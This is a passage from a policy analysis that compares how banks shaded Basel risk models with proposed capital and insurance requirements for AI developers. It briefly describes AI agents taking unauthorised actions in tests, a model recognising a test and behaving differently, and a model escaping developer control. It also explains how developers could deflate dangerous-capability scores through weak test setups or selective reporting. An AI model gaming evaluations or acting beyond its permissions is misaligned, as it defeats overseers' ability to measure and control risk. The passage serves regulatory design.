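The companies' later defaults did not justify the lower estimates. Between 2008 and 2012, the average estimate was 1.8% for loans in approved portfolios and 2.6% for the others, yet the loans in approved portfolios defaulted slightly more often. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for those loans, an increase of 76%. The banks also charged more interest on them, an average of 8.8% against 7.9% for the others, though Behn and colleagues inferred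 these rates from repayments for a smaller sample. Charging more for loans they reported as safer suggests that the banks knew more about the risk than their models showed.

Behn and colleagues, who do not call this fraud, found that a bank's estimate for an existing loan did not change significantly when the loan moved into an approved portfolio. The gap appeared in new loans. In 2009, estimates fell short of actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more for model-based loans made in the year after the reform than for those made in the year before. The shortfall was larger at banks with less capital, and at banks whose version of the rules let them estimate more of the formula's inputs. Weaker models are unlikely to explain this, because supervisors approved the better-tested models first, and these were better at predicting which borrowers would default.

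The reform also shifted lending towards large banks. Only they could afford the modelling, and they expanded their lending by about 9% relative to the banks that kept the standard approach. A model-based requirement for AI operators could similarly favour Google over a start-up, regardless of which was safer.

### Why risk weights fell after approval

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, studied 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. After supervisors let a bank use its own models, its average risk weight fell by about 2.9 percentage points. For the average bank, that meant a drop from 51.5% to 48.6%, which raised the capital ratio from 10.6% to 11.2% without any new capital. They considered four possible reasons for the drop.

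| Possible reason | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Banks switched to safer loans | The fall disappears after adjusting for types of loan | The average fall did, in a small sample, but the fall at weakly capitalised banks did not |
| The old weights were too high | Banks can hold less capital without becoming fragile | Among banks that later failed or needed rescue, weakly capitalised ones with their own models had reported falling risk |
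| The models were honestly wrong | Banks with falling weights make more bad loans, and strict auditing makes little difference | Weakly capitalised banks did not report more bad loans, and weights fell less where auditing was stricter |
| Banks shaded their estimates | The fall is largest at banks short of capital and under stretched supervisors | It was |

Mariathasan and Merrouche conclude that shading explains part of the fall. Their evidence is weaker than the German evidence because they compare whole balance sheets rather than two estimates for the same borrower. They also acknowledge that weakly capitalised banks may have been slower to classify loans as bad, which would make those banks' models look better than they were.

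### Trading losses above the forecast

Trading desks allow a quicker check, because a bank reports a value at risk and sees its profit or loss the next day. At the 99% level, the loss should exceed the reported figure on one day in 100, or about 0.63 days a quarter. This holds however much risk the bank takes, so a reckless bank that reports honestly should have no more such breaches than a cautious one.

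Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly records from large US, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to the expected number. But when a bank started a quarter with equity capital one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches that quarter. Most breaches came in 2007 to 2009, so they adjusted for the quarter to remove shocks that hit all banks alike.

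Some banks that were shorter of capital may still have been worse prepared for the crisis too. Begley and colleagues addressed this by using a jump in the penalty at the fifth breach in a year. A bank with up to four breaches faces no extra requirement, while a fifth brings closer supervision and a higher capital requirement. A bank with four therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, and a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just over the threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. Model quality is unlikely to drop that sharply between four breaches and five, although banks with five may also have been having a worse run in the markets.

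### Shading or honest disagreement?

Banks can also disagree about risk without any motive to game the measure. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) compared 32 banks' assessments of the same borrowers, mostly governments, banks and large companies that rarely default. If every bank had started with a 10% capital ratio, the differences in their estimates would have moved that ratio by less than one percentage point at 22 banks and by up to two points at the most extreme. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were, partly because they had so few defaults to learn from.

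In December the Basel Committee published a similar exercise for trading, in which 17 banks calculated capital for identical portfolios. For the most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the banks' answers was 24% to 30% of the average. Making the banks use the same length of data and the same calculation method removed about a third of the differences in value at risk. The banks' answers generally varied more for more complicated trades.

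These exercises show how much the models differ but not why. The banks had no capital at stake in the made-up portfolios, and nobody knew the right answer. To detect shading, researchers need either later losses to compare with the estimates or variation in how much each bank gains from a low estimate, and the German study had both.

*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the default probabilities that 15 banks reported for large US loans they shared. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities, by as much as one percentage point, which could change a typical loan's risk-weighted amount by a third. The low-capital banks might have been bolder about risk, so the paper also follows each bank over time, and it finds that a bank's estimates still moved with its capital. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the variation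 in the loans' interest rates, as if the banks had left out information they used to set those rates. Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, though, when their estimates did not yet set their capital requirements.

The most recent US evidence points against gaming. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues (2026) used Federal Reserve records of shared loans and found a median gap of 0.51 percentage points between the highest and lowest risk estimates for the same borrower, about 90% of the median estimate. Much of this gap seems to come from banks reading the same accounts differently. For transport companies, the weight that banks put on profitability varied about fourfold. Banks short of capital did not report systematically lower risk, and they stayed closer to their own models than other banks did, the opposite of what would be expected if they were gaming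 the measure. The more pessimistic lenders were also more likely to leave a loan later, which suggests they believed their own estimates.

Jin and colleagues do not rule out bias. The two American results may also differ because the rules changed. Since 2014, the largest US banks have had to meet the standard requirement as well as the one from their models, so a low estimate gains them nothing once the standard requirement is higher. If that is the reason, the newer result shows that a floor can work, but not that banks report honestly without one.

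### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers get into trouble. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades in London. The positions were so large that other traders called Bruno Iksil, who worked there, the London Whale.

The office's trades had pushed the bank over its value-at-risk limit that January. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new model that cut its value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate investigation. The breach ended, and by the end of March the office had tripled the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion. On 10 May the bank went back to the old method and restated the office's first-quarter figure from $67 million to $129 million, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*.

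JPMorgan's own task force later found that staff ran the new model by copying numbers between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The task force also found that the office had pressed for quick approval, which may have led the bank's reviewers to overlook flaws.

The spreadsheet error was apparently accidental, but if it had doubled the measured risk, the traders would have complained within days. Because it was in their favour, they had no reason to look for it. Firms can end up with optimistic models by checking unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. A correct model would have kept the office over its limit, though it would not have predicted the $6.2 billion loss, which built up over months.

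### Shopping for a lenient judge

Before 2008, a bank selling mortgage securities could show a deal to several rating agencies, learn the rating each was likely to give, and hire the ones it preferred. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, which fits the idea that sellers had picked the most generous agency. John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2012) found that one leading agency often gave CDOs larger AAA tranches than its main model supported. The CDOs whose AAA tranches were enlarged the most later had the worst downgrades.

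Shopping for ratings distorts the result even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency wrongly passes a bad security 20% of the time, and the agencies make their mistakes independently. A seller who can ask three agencies has a 49% chance of finding at least one that passes it, and a seller who can ask five has a 67% chance.

Connecticut's AI pilot allows up to five private verifiers, and Weil expects developers to shop among them in the same way. California's SB 813, which failed this year, would have made certification more valuable by protecting certified developers from lawsuits. Supporters of private verifiers answer that the government can withdraw the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. Weil replies that governments lack the technical expertise to spot leniency, which was the reason for using private verifiers.

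Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, the American company that manufacturers pay to test their products and whose mark appears on billions of them. Weil notes that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Weil argues that it still works because buyers are usually the people a product might hurt, so they insist on a serious test. An AI model's victims, however, may never have dealt with the developer.

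Developers could also shop for insurers, and the cheapest quote will often come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk. An insurer that underpriced ordinary losses would soon correct its price as claims came in, but a developer could still find one that ignores catastrophes.

### Penalties, floors and bans

Regulators have tried several ways to get banks to report their risk honestly. For trading, they use back-testing, which means counting breaches, the days when losses exceed the reported value at risk. The capital requirement is at least three times the reported value at risk, and the multiplier rises when there are too many breaches in a year, reaching four at ten.

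The penalty is weaker than it sounds. If losses follow a bell curve and the year has 250 trading days, a bank that understates its value at risk by 10% has about 4.5 breaches a year on average, and in roughly half of all years it has four or fewer and faces no penalty. A bank that understates by 25% has about ten. Its multiplier rises from three to four, but applied to 75% of the true figure, that gives three times the true figure, the same capital an honest bank holds. Supervisors can also withdraw approval for the model. Under the same assumptions, an honest bank has five or more breaches about one year in nine through bad luck alone.

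The penalty also comes late, so a bank short of capital may accept a higher requirement next year in return for a lower one now. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) also describes this trade-off. Back-testing works only because trading produces a result every day, so nobody could back-test a claim that a catastrophe has a one-in-2,000 chance each year.

*Rational blinders*, a theoretical paper on banks' internal models, shows that if a regulator raises capital requirements without checking the models, more banks may adopt optimistic ones, because each point taken off the risk estimate then saves more capital. Better supervision seems to help. Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) found in *Supranational Supervision* that banks had to hold more capital for loans to the same company after a European supervisor took over from national ones, which had treated larger banks more leniently.

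The output floor is a blunter tool. Under the Basel package of 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach assigns the company loans a 100% weight, the floor is 5.8% capital. The bank that reports a 0.5% default probability would then hold 5.8% instead of 5.6%, so the floor does little to deter moderate understatement. A bank that reports 0.1% would have to hold 5.8% instead of the 2.4% the formula requires. But this also applies to a bank whose borrowers really are that safe, which loses the lower requirement it would have had for choosing them.

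The Basel Committee's 2017 package ended internal models for operational risk and for banks' shareholdings, and stopped banks from estimating their own losses on defaulted loans to the largest companies. When the Committee first proposed such limits, Thomas Hoenig, a senior US bank regulator, called the internal-model approach "usually gamed pretty easily", according to *Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs*.

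Governments have moved at different speeds.

| | Internal credit models | Output floor | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Kept, with limits | Rises each year to 72.5% in 2030 | In force since January 2025, with the floor at 55% |
| UK | Kept, with limits | Rises each year to 72.5% in 2030 | Due to start in January 2027 |
| US | Would go | Not needed for credit risk without internal models | Proposed in March 2026, with the older double requirement as the starting point |

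Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* says the US version of Basel III replaces the choice between standard and internal approaches with a single "Expanded Risk Based" approach. The March proposals cover banks of every size, according to a summary from Columbia Law School.

The Basel Committee found in its 2013 trading exercise that a floor may not reduce variation if its inputs come from banks' models, and the EU's version has this weakness. Until the end of 2032, an EU bank calculating the floor may give an unrated company a risk weight of 65% instead of 100% if the bank itself estimates the company's default probability at 0.5% or less. A bank that reports 0.5% instead of 1% for such a company therefore lowers its floor as well as its requirement.

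### What an AI developer could shade

Suppose a law required $10 billion of capital from a developer whose model fails a test of its ability to do a dangerous task, and $5 billion from one whose model passes. As in the earlier example, passing saves $350 million a year. The test has 200 questions, and a model passes if it answers 40 or fewer correctly. A model that would get 22% right in the long run passes about 28% of the time by luck. If the developer runs the test five times with fresh questions and reports only the lowest score, it passes about 80% of the time without falsifying a score.

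Developers already choose among results in this way when they want to look capable. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, before it launched Llama 4. Meta then publicised the high ranking of a version tuned for conversation, but released a different one. Scores also depend on how the test is run. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI tested the released model the next spring and got about 10%. OpenAI had used more computing power, and the two sets of problems differed somewhat.

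A developer would want a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, and a low score is much easier to produce than a high one. A high score requires a model that can solve at least some hard problems, but a developer can get a low score from a capable model by giving it too little time, withholding a useful tool or stopping after the first clumsy prompt. Each of these could pass for an ordinary choice about how to run the test. An inspector would have to show that a more determined tester could have got a higher score from the model.

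A developer could also lower its reported rate by choosing favourable definitions. When the UK's AI Security Institute counted unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, its own staff decided what counted. A developer that judged half of those cases to be harmless misunderstandings would report a rate of 4% instead of the Institute's 8%. Even a developer that counts fairly may report a misleading rate if its model recognises the test and behaves differently during it.

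Parts of the banking research could be repeated on AI companies. A regulator could introduce the capital rule for some models before others, as Germany did with loan portfolios, and see whether scores improve only where they affect capital. It could also have several testers assess the same model before any money depends on the result, to measure how much they honestly disagree.

### Who supplies the number

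The AI proposals described earlier differ widely in who measures the risk, which affects how a developer could lower its capital requirement without making its system safer.

| Proposal | Who supplies the measure | An easy way to lower the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve on token revenue | The developer's accounts, and outside testers for the safety tier | Sell AI as part of another product, so less revenue counts |
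| Compulsory insurance (Weil) | An insurer | Hide bad results, or choose the least curious insurer |
| Mutual | Rival developers | Go easy on rivals who go easy in return |
| Catastrophe bond with a safety index | Investors, using scores from evaluation groups | Limit what the evaluators can see |
| AI risk bond | The developer writes the trigger, and auditors rate it | Write a trigger that will almost never occur |
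| Shared liability (Friedman) | A regulator, from computing use, model size and revenue | Do more of the work in ways the formula does not count |
| Fee for public insurance (Trout) | A government agency and a survey of experts, some of them developers | Give low estimates in the survey |

Insurance law often lets an insurer refuse to pay if a client hid something important, so a developer that conceals a bad test result risks losing its cover. A regulator may lack this sanction. But refusing to pay would leave victims unpaid. The US rocket-launch rule protects victims by making insurers pay them even when the operator has broken the policy's terms, but this weakens the deterrent against concealment.

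Computing use and revenue are harder to hide because a regulator can check them against invoices and tax records. But only tests and inspections show whether a developer's safeguards have improved, and the developer usually controls the evaluators' access to the model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could choose the model version, the tools and the number of attempts themselves.

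## Do requirements tighten at the wrong time?

Even if nobody games a capital requirement, it can do damage by rising when operators are least able to meet it. Economists call a requirement procyclical if it loosens in good times and tightens in bad ones, which amplifies both. Basel II made procyclicality a central concern in banking, and insurance has a similar problem.

### How one bank's loss becomes a credit squeeze

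Suppose a bank has lent $100 billion to companies that each have a 1% chance of defaulting within a year. The Basel II formula requires capital of 7.4%, or $7.4 billion, and the bank holds $8 billion when a recession begins.

1. The bank loses $1 billion more than its reserves cover, so its capital falls to $7 billion.
2. Its models now put the chance of default at 2%. At that level the formula requires 9.2%, or $9.2 billion.
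3. The bank is $2.2 billion short, and investors don't want to buy bank shares in a recession. It lends less instead. At 9.2%, its $7 billion supports only about $76 billion of loans.
4. Other banks are doing the same. Companies that cannot renew their loans cut spending or default, which adds to the banks' losses and raises their risk estimates again.

The loss alone would have forced a much smaller cut. If the charge had stayed at 7.4%, the bank could have kept nearly $95 billion of its loans.

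### German lending after Lehman Brothers

The staged introduction of Basel II that exposed German banks' low default estimates also allowed a test of this mechanism, because it was still under way when the US investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (Behn, Haselmann and Wachtel, 2013) compared loans to the same company under model-based and fixed capital charges, so a fall in that company's demand for credit could not explain any difference between them. The average estimated chance of default rose from 4.1% before the failure to 7.8% after it. Capital charges on the model-based loans rose by about half a percentage point, while the fixed charges stayed the same.

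The final version of *Pro-Cyclical Capital Regulation and Lending* (2016) reports that banks cut model-based loans by 2.1 to 3.9 percentage points more than other loans. This is a large effect, since the average loan in the earlier paper's sample shrank by just under 4%. Companies could not make up the difference elsewhere. In the 2013 version, total borrowing fell by 5% to 10% more at firms that had only model-based loans than at firms that had none. Banks with little capital made the deepest cuts, and banks generally cut their largest loans most, as the mechanism predicts.

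The effect on lending was still milder than in the worked example. The average capital charge on these loans rose from about 3.5% to 4.0%, so a bank with no spare capital would have had to shrink them by about 13%. The extra cut in lending was less than a third of that, presumably because most banks had some spare capital or saved capital elsewhere.

Behn and colleagues do not say whether the rule did more harm than good, because a bank that lends less in a recession may also be less likely to fail. Rafael Repullo and Javier Suarez (2013) weighed the two effects in a model economy where banks cannot raise new capital every year. In their model, Basel II cut lending more sharply in recessions than Basel I did, but it also made banks safer. The economy did better under Basel II unless bank failures did little damage to society. Their results also favoured requirements that are higher but vary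 less, as in Basel III. The choice between Basel I and Basel II depends on how much damage a failure does, which is the hardest thing to estimate for an AI operator.

### Cycles that regulators did not create

Firms can produce the same cycle without a capital rule. *Liquidity and Leverage* (Adrian and Shin, 2008) gives the example of a firm that holds $100 of securities, funded by $90 of debt and $10 of capital, and aims to keep its assets at ten times its capital. If prices rise by 1%, its assets are worth $101 and its capital is $11. To get back to ten times, it borrows $9 and buys more securities. If its securities then lose $1 in value, it has to sell $9 of them. When many firms do this together, their buying pushes prices up further and their selling pushes them down further.

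The five largest independent US investment banks were a more extreme case. In records running to early 2008, they borrowed more per dollar of capital as their assets grew and less as their assets shrank. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, traced this to the firms' risk limits, which kept value at risk roughly constant relative to capital. From 2001 to early 2007, value at risk per dollar of assets barely moved, so the limits allowed plenty of borrowing. It then jumped to more than five standard deviations above its earlier average, and the firms shed assets in the middle of the crisis.

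In the theoretical part of the 2014 paper, a bank's lenders impose such a limit to stop the bank from taking excessive risks with their money. If that is right, removing risk-based charges would weaken the cycle but not end it. Lenders who finance an AI operator's data centres could demand more collateral after an accident, whatever the regulator did.

### Averages and buffers

One remedy is to estimate risk over a whole economic cycle instead of as it stands today, as the German banks did. If half of all years have a 1% default rate and the other half 2%, the average is 1.5% and the formula requires 8.4% every year. The bank in the example would still lose $1 billion in the recession, but its required percentage would not rise. This method needs records from at least one full cycle. It also assumes that bad years pass, so a bank could mistake a lasting deterioration for a temporary one.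 That mistake would be especially easy with AI, where a run of large losses might mean the systems had become permanently more dangerous.

Basel III added two buffers on top of the minimum capital requirement. The first, the capital conservation buffer, is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. A bank may let its capital fall into this buffer during a crisis, but it then faces limits on dividends and bonuses, which usually get stricter as its capital approaches the minimum. Regulators wanted these limits because many banks had kept paying dividends through the 2007–09 crisis. At Lloyds TSB, dividends came to 167% of losses.

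National authorities are meant to raise the countercyclical buffer, normally to at most 2.5%, when lending grows dangerously fast, and to lower it in a crisis. Behn and colleagues doubt that this would have helped Germany in 2008, because the shock came from abroad and a regulator cannot build up a buffer against a shock it does not foresee.

### What banks did in 2020

The pandemic was the first big test of both buffers. Supervisors encouraged banks to use their capital to keep lending, but many seemed reluctant. *Caution do not cross*, by Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, compared how much 376 euro-area banks lent to the same companies. The quarter of banks with the least capital above their buffers lent about 3.5% less than the others. Companies that depended on those banks borrowed about 2.5% less than other companies and employed close to 1% fewer people.

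The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Buffer usability and cyclicality in the Basel framework* (2022) reviews this and other research. A study of 16 large US banks also found that those with less headroom lent less to smaller firms, but a study of a broader set of US banks found no link. In the Committee's own international data, the link was no longer statistically significant after allowing for differences between banks. Governments were also guaranteeing loans and supporting borrowers, so the evidence doesn't show how banks would behave without that help.

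Banks have understandable reasons to avoid using a buffer. A bank that uses its buffer may have to cut its dividend, and investors expect the bank to rebuild the buffer later at their expense. Before 2008, many American banks kept their capital ratios just above the 10% level at which regulators class a bank as well capitalised.

Lowering a requirement seems to work better than letting banks fall short of it. The Basel Committee found that banks whose requirements fell in 2020 kept up their lending better. The evidence for the countercyclical buffer alone was weaker, probably because there was so little to release. The buffer came to 0.1% of risk-weighted assets in the euro area before the pandemic, according to GlobalCapital's *Banks question capital buffers after stressful year*. For a bank with €100 billion of such assets, releasing it would free €100 million, compared with €2.5 billion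 if the buffer had been full. Several countries, including Australia, Sweden and the UK, have since decided to keep 1% to 2% in place during normal times so that they have something to release.

### When insurers withdraw

Insurance has a similar cycle. In a soft market, insurers have plenty of capital and compete by lowering premiums and loosening terms. After large losses, the market hardens. Insurers have less capital to back new policies and think the risk is higher, so they charge more and cover less.

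The attacks of September 2001 produced an extreme version of this. Within a week, aviation insurers gave notice that they would cancel most cover for harm to people on the ground from hijacked or bombed aircraft. Laws and contracts barred airlines from flying without it, so governments had to provide cover themselves to keep aircraft in the air. Trout and colleagues describe a similar effect on construction. Banks lend for large buildings only if the owner is insured, so when insurers excluded terrorism, some projects stopped. They estimate that the attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost output, with deaths and destroyed property accounting for $56 billion. They attribute most of the rest to fear, and think the loss of insurance made it worse, but do not say by how much.

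The amount of construction that stopped is uncertain. The Real Estate Roundtable, a lobby group for property owners, counted $15.5 billion of delayed or cancelled projects in 2002, while it was campaigning for federal support. Cover for smaller risks was already returning when Congress created the terrorism backstop that November. The shock may have been short for most businesses, but it was severe for airports and landmark buildings.

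Cyber insurance tightened more gradually. After ransomware claims surged, US cyber premiums in the last quarter of 2021 were 130% higher than a year earlier, according to the broker Marsh. By mid-2023 they were falling. Insurers also used the tight market to require precautions, such as a second login step for staff, and turned away some clients who would not adopt them. So a sudden tightening can make clients safer, if the insurer knows which precautions to require and the client has time to adopt them.

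### The first large AI incident

Suppose an AI model from one developer causes $50 billion of damage. Because developers use similar methods, insurers and regulators would probably conclude that rival models are also more dangerous than they had thought. Capital charges could then rise for every developer at once, including those that had done nothing wrong.

A rival valued at $60 billion might hold $7 billion of capital against a requirement of $5 billion. After the incident, the regulator raises the requirement to $15 billion, so the rival needs another $8 billion. At its old value, it could raise the money by selling new investors about 12% of the company. If its value has fallen to $20 billion, it would have to sell about 29%, assuming anyone is willing to invest.

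For insurance, the bigger threat is that cover becomes unavailable. A developer with billions in revenue could afford to pay several times more for a $300 million policy, but it would have to shut down if insurers withdrew a policy that the law required. The one-year policies in Weil's plan would keep premiums current but expose developers to each swing in the market. Catastrophe bonds last longer, and a developer whose bonds expired in different years would need to replace only some of its cover after a shock.

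The people who supply the money would also be poorer. Investors could lose on AI catastrophe bonds and AI shares together, as Reti and Weil acknowledge, and insurers hold shares too. According to Trout and colleagues, the top AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release, so even an insurer with no AI clients could lose capital in an AI crash. They warn that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of output if it set off a general slowdown and insurers withdrew. This scenario is not a forecast, but the size of the AI investment boom makes it hard to dismiss.

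AI shares might not all fall together after an accident. When a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers in July 2024, its shares fell 11% in a day, while those of its rival SentinelOne rose by about 8%. After the Three Mile Island accident, Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis (1983) found that shares in other utilities with nuclear plants fell more than shares in utilities without them. Investors apparently blamed one company in the first case and a whole technology in the second. If an AI model deleted customers' files, investors might react as they did to CrowdStrike's failure. If a model escaped its developer's control, they would probably react more as they did to Three Mile Island.

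### Slowing down after a disaster

A sudden cut in bank lending is mostly harmful because it hurts sound companies that had nothing to do with the losses, but safety might require a sudden cut in AI development. If a model has just caused a catastrophe for reasons nobody understands, other developers should arguably stop training similar models until somebody finds out why. A capital charge that rises after the disaster would push them to stop without waiting for a regulator to act.

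But the same charge falls on the company that has to pay the victims. Japan stopped its nuclear reactors for safety checks after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and by May 2012 none was running. TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, therefore lost the income from its undamaged reactors just as it owed huge sums in compensation. The government had to put in 1 trillion yen and take control of the company. The shutdown may well have been right, but it left taxpayers paying more of the cost.

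AI systems may also be needed for the repairs. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Mythos model, compared with 258 in all of 2025. If an AI-assisted cyberattack led every developer to withdraw its models, defenders would lose a tool for fixing flaws, while attackers who had already copied an openly released model would still have it.

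A higher charge does not determine which activities a developer cuts. A developer short of money might stop training, or it might lay off its safety staff and keep training. A regulator could instead pause new training runs and releases while allowing the developer to keep selling its existing products if they seemed safe. Limits on dividends and bonuses, like those in the capital conservation buffer for banks, would help keep money available for victims.

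The regulator would also need to let the developer spend its capital. The economist Charles Goodhart tells of a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because a local rule requires a taxi to be waiting there at all times. Similarly, if a developer must always hold $10 billion, paying $6 billion to victims puts it in breach of the rule. The rule should therefore specify in advance that the requirement falls by whatever the developer pays out, and that the developer has several years to rebuild its capital.

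### Quiet years

For AI, loosening requirements at the wrong time may be more dangerous than tightening them at the wrong time. Suppose a charge starts at $100 million and falls by 10% after each year without a large loss. After three such years it is $73 million. In that time, the length of task that an AI agent can complete alone would grow 512-fold if it kept doubling every four months. The charge would be lowest just before the first large loss, when the models were the most capable yet.

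The investment banks' value at risk similarly gave little warning in the years before 2007, and insurers charged nothing for terrorism cover before September 2001, although the danger was present in both cases.

A capital charge could fall even while incidents rise, depending on what it is measured against. Trout and colleagues combined public incident reports, companies' own disclosures and lawsuits into an index of AI incidents, and compared it with an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose almost fourfold and use about nineteenfold. A charge based on incidents per unit of use would have fallen by about 80%, while one based on total incidents would have nearly quadrupled. The data are rough, but the ratio still fell by about 70% to 90% when they left out any one source. Most of the incidents were small. The ratio is useful evidence about everyday reliability, but Trout and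 colleagues think the worst possible incident is becoming more severe.

### Losses, prices or capability

The designs differ in what makes the charge move.

| The charge follows | In quiet years | After a large incident | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses, such as claims and past accidents | It falls | It rises, possibly for every developer | It gives no warning of the first catastrophe |
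| Market prices, such as premiums and bond coupons | It tends to fall as insurers compete | It jumps, and cover may disappear | It reflects investors' own losses as well as the developer's risk |
| Capability and scale, such as test results, computing and number of users | It rises as models improve and spread | It stays the same or falls as use declines, unless the regulator acts | It can rise for a careful developer whose risk has not changed |

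A charge on capability and scale has the best timing. Developers would pay more during a boom, when investors are eager to fund them, and the charge would not jump after an accident. However, a charge directly proportional to task length would rise eightfold a year at the current pace, and no developer could keep up with that for long. A regulator would have to group models into a few broad levels and decide how much the charge rises at each one. As with the countercyclical buffer, it would also have to raise the charge while nothing was going wrong and developers were insisting that their record was clean.

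Prices and losses would still be useful for setting requirements for ordinary harms. A surge in claims over chatbot mistakes is information about risk, and a developer can usually survive paying more as a result. The argument for ignoring recent events is strongest for the top layer of cover, where a single accident could otherwise move the requirement by billions.

Evidence after the first large incidents should show whether raising everyone's charge together is justified. Inspectors could check rival models for the same fault. A general increase would be reasonable if most of them had it, but if only the failed model did, the other increases would be mostly panic. Later claims could also show that the market had overreacted, for example if premiums doubled for every insured business but claims rose only among one developer's customers.

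Insurance renewal dates would allow a test like the German one. Businesses that insure their use of AI renew their policies at different times. A business that renewed a week before an incident would keep its old premium for almost a year, while a similar business that renewed a week after it would pay the new one. Comparing the two groups would show whether higher premiums led businesses to add safeguards, use AI less, or drop their insurance. There are too few frontier developers to compare this way, so a regulator would have to judge their likely response from how their customers behaved.

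## Does posted money make operators safer and pay victims?

No law has yet required a frontier developer to post money against harm, so nobody has seen how one would behave. Oil drillers, petrol stations, tanker owners and coal miners have faced such laws for decades, and economists have measured how some of them responded.

### Texas makes every driller post a bond

The owner of an exhausted oil well has to plug it with cement to keep oil and salt water from leaking into groundwater. Plugging costs thousands of dollars and earns nothing, so a company with few assets may prefer to go out of business and leave the job to the state. To discourage this, Texas passed a law in 2001 that required every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Until then, most producers had paid a $100 annual fee instead, which the state allowed for companies with clean records.

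The bond was $2 for each foot of well depth, or a company could post a blanket bond of $25,000 for up to ten wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, or $250,000 for 100 or more. Almost all companies bought the bond from an insurer or bank instead of depositing cash. Sellers typically charged safe customers 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value a year and risky ones 10% to 15% or more, and they sometimes demanded collateral. A $25,000 bond might cost $500 a year at 2% or $3,750 at 15%. A fifth of Texas producers earned less than about $27,000 a year. If the state claimed on a bond, the seller would try to recover the money from the company, so a bond encouraged carelessness less than ordinary insurance would.

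*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares similar companies in the same month, some with a bond and some without one yet. The comparison was possible because each company had to comply with the law when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the company had first applied for a licence, which had nothing to do with its safety.

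Many small companies left the industry. The figures below, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix*, show the share of companies that left each year, counting from March.

| Size of company | 2001, before the bond | 2002, as it took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
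| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Boomhower estimates that the bond pushed out 5% to 7% of all producers. Departures then fell below their old level, so some of these companies may have left only a little sooner than they would have anyway. In an earlier version of the study, in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), Boomhower found that companies leaving in 2002 had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed. Other operators took over about 88% of the departing companies' leases. The small companies that stayed cut their output by about 5%.

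Far fewer companies abandoned their wells after the bond took effect. Departing companies had been leaving about 16 unplugged wells a month, and afterward they left about three. The total rate of abandonment per lease fell by 65%, and by 76% among the smallest four-fifths of companies. Violations of the water-protection rules fell by about a quarter, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) shows that small drillers account for the drop. The earlier version of the study suggests that most of this improvement came from companies that stayed in business rather than from the departure of the worst ones.

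Blowouts, in which a driller loses control of a well's pressure, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% relative to Louisiana. The bond probably did not cause all of this decline. Before the law, the small companies that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas accounted for only 40% of blowouts, so the total would have fallen by only 40% even if they had stopped having blowouts altogether. Large companies must have improved too, although the bond cost them very little. The evidence on abandoned wells is stronger, because the drop came just as departing companies began to have bonds, and comparing with Louisiana barely changes the result.

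Texas got these results from small bonds. At the state's estimate of $2 a foot, a company with 99 wells of average depth would have needed about $650,000 to plug them all, but its blanket bond was $50,000. The bond's seller still had to judge whether the company was likely to leave its wells unplugged, and sellers charged high premiums to companies that seemed likely to.

### Fuel tanks and oil tankers

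In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began requiring petrol stations to show that they could pay at least $1 million for a leak from an underground tank. Michigan and neighbouring states set up public funds to provide the cover, and charged every station the same regardless of how likely its tanks were to leak. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and left station owners to buy private insurance.

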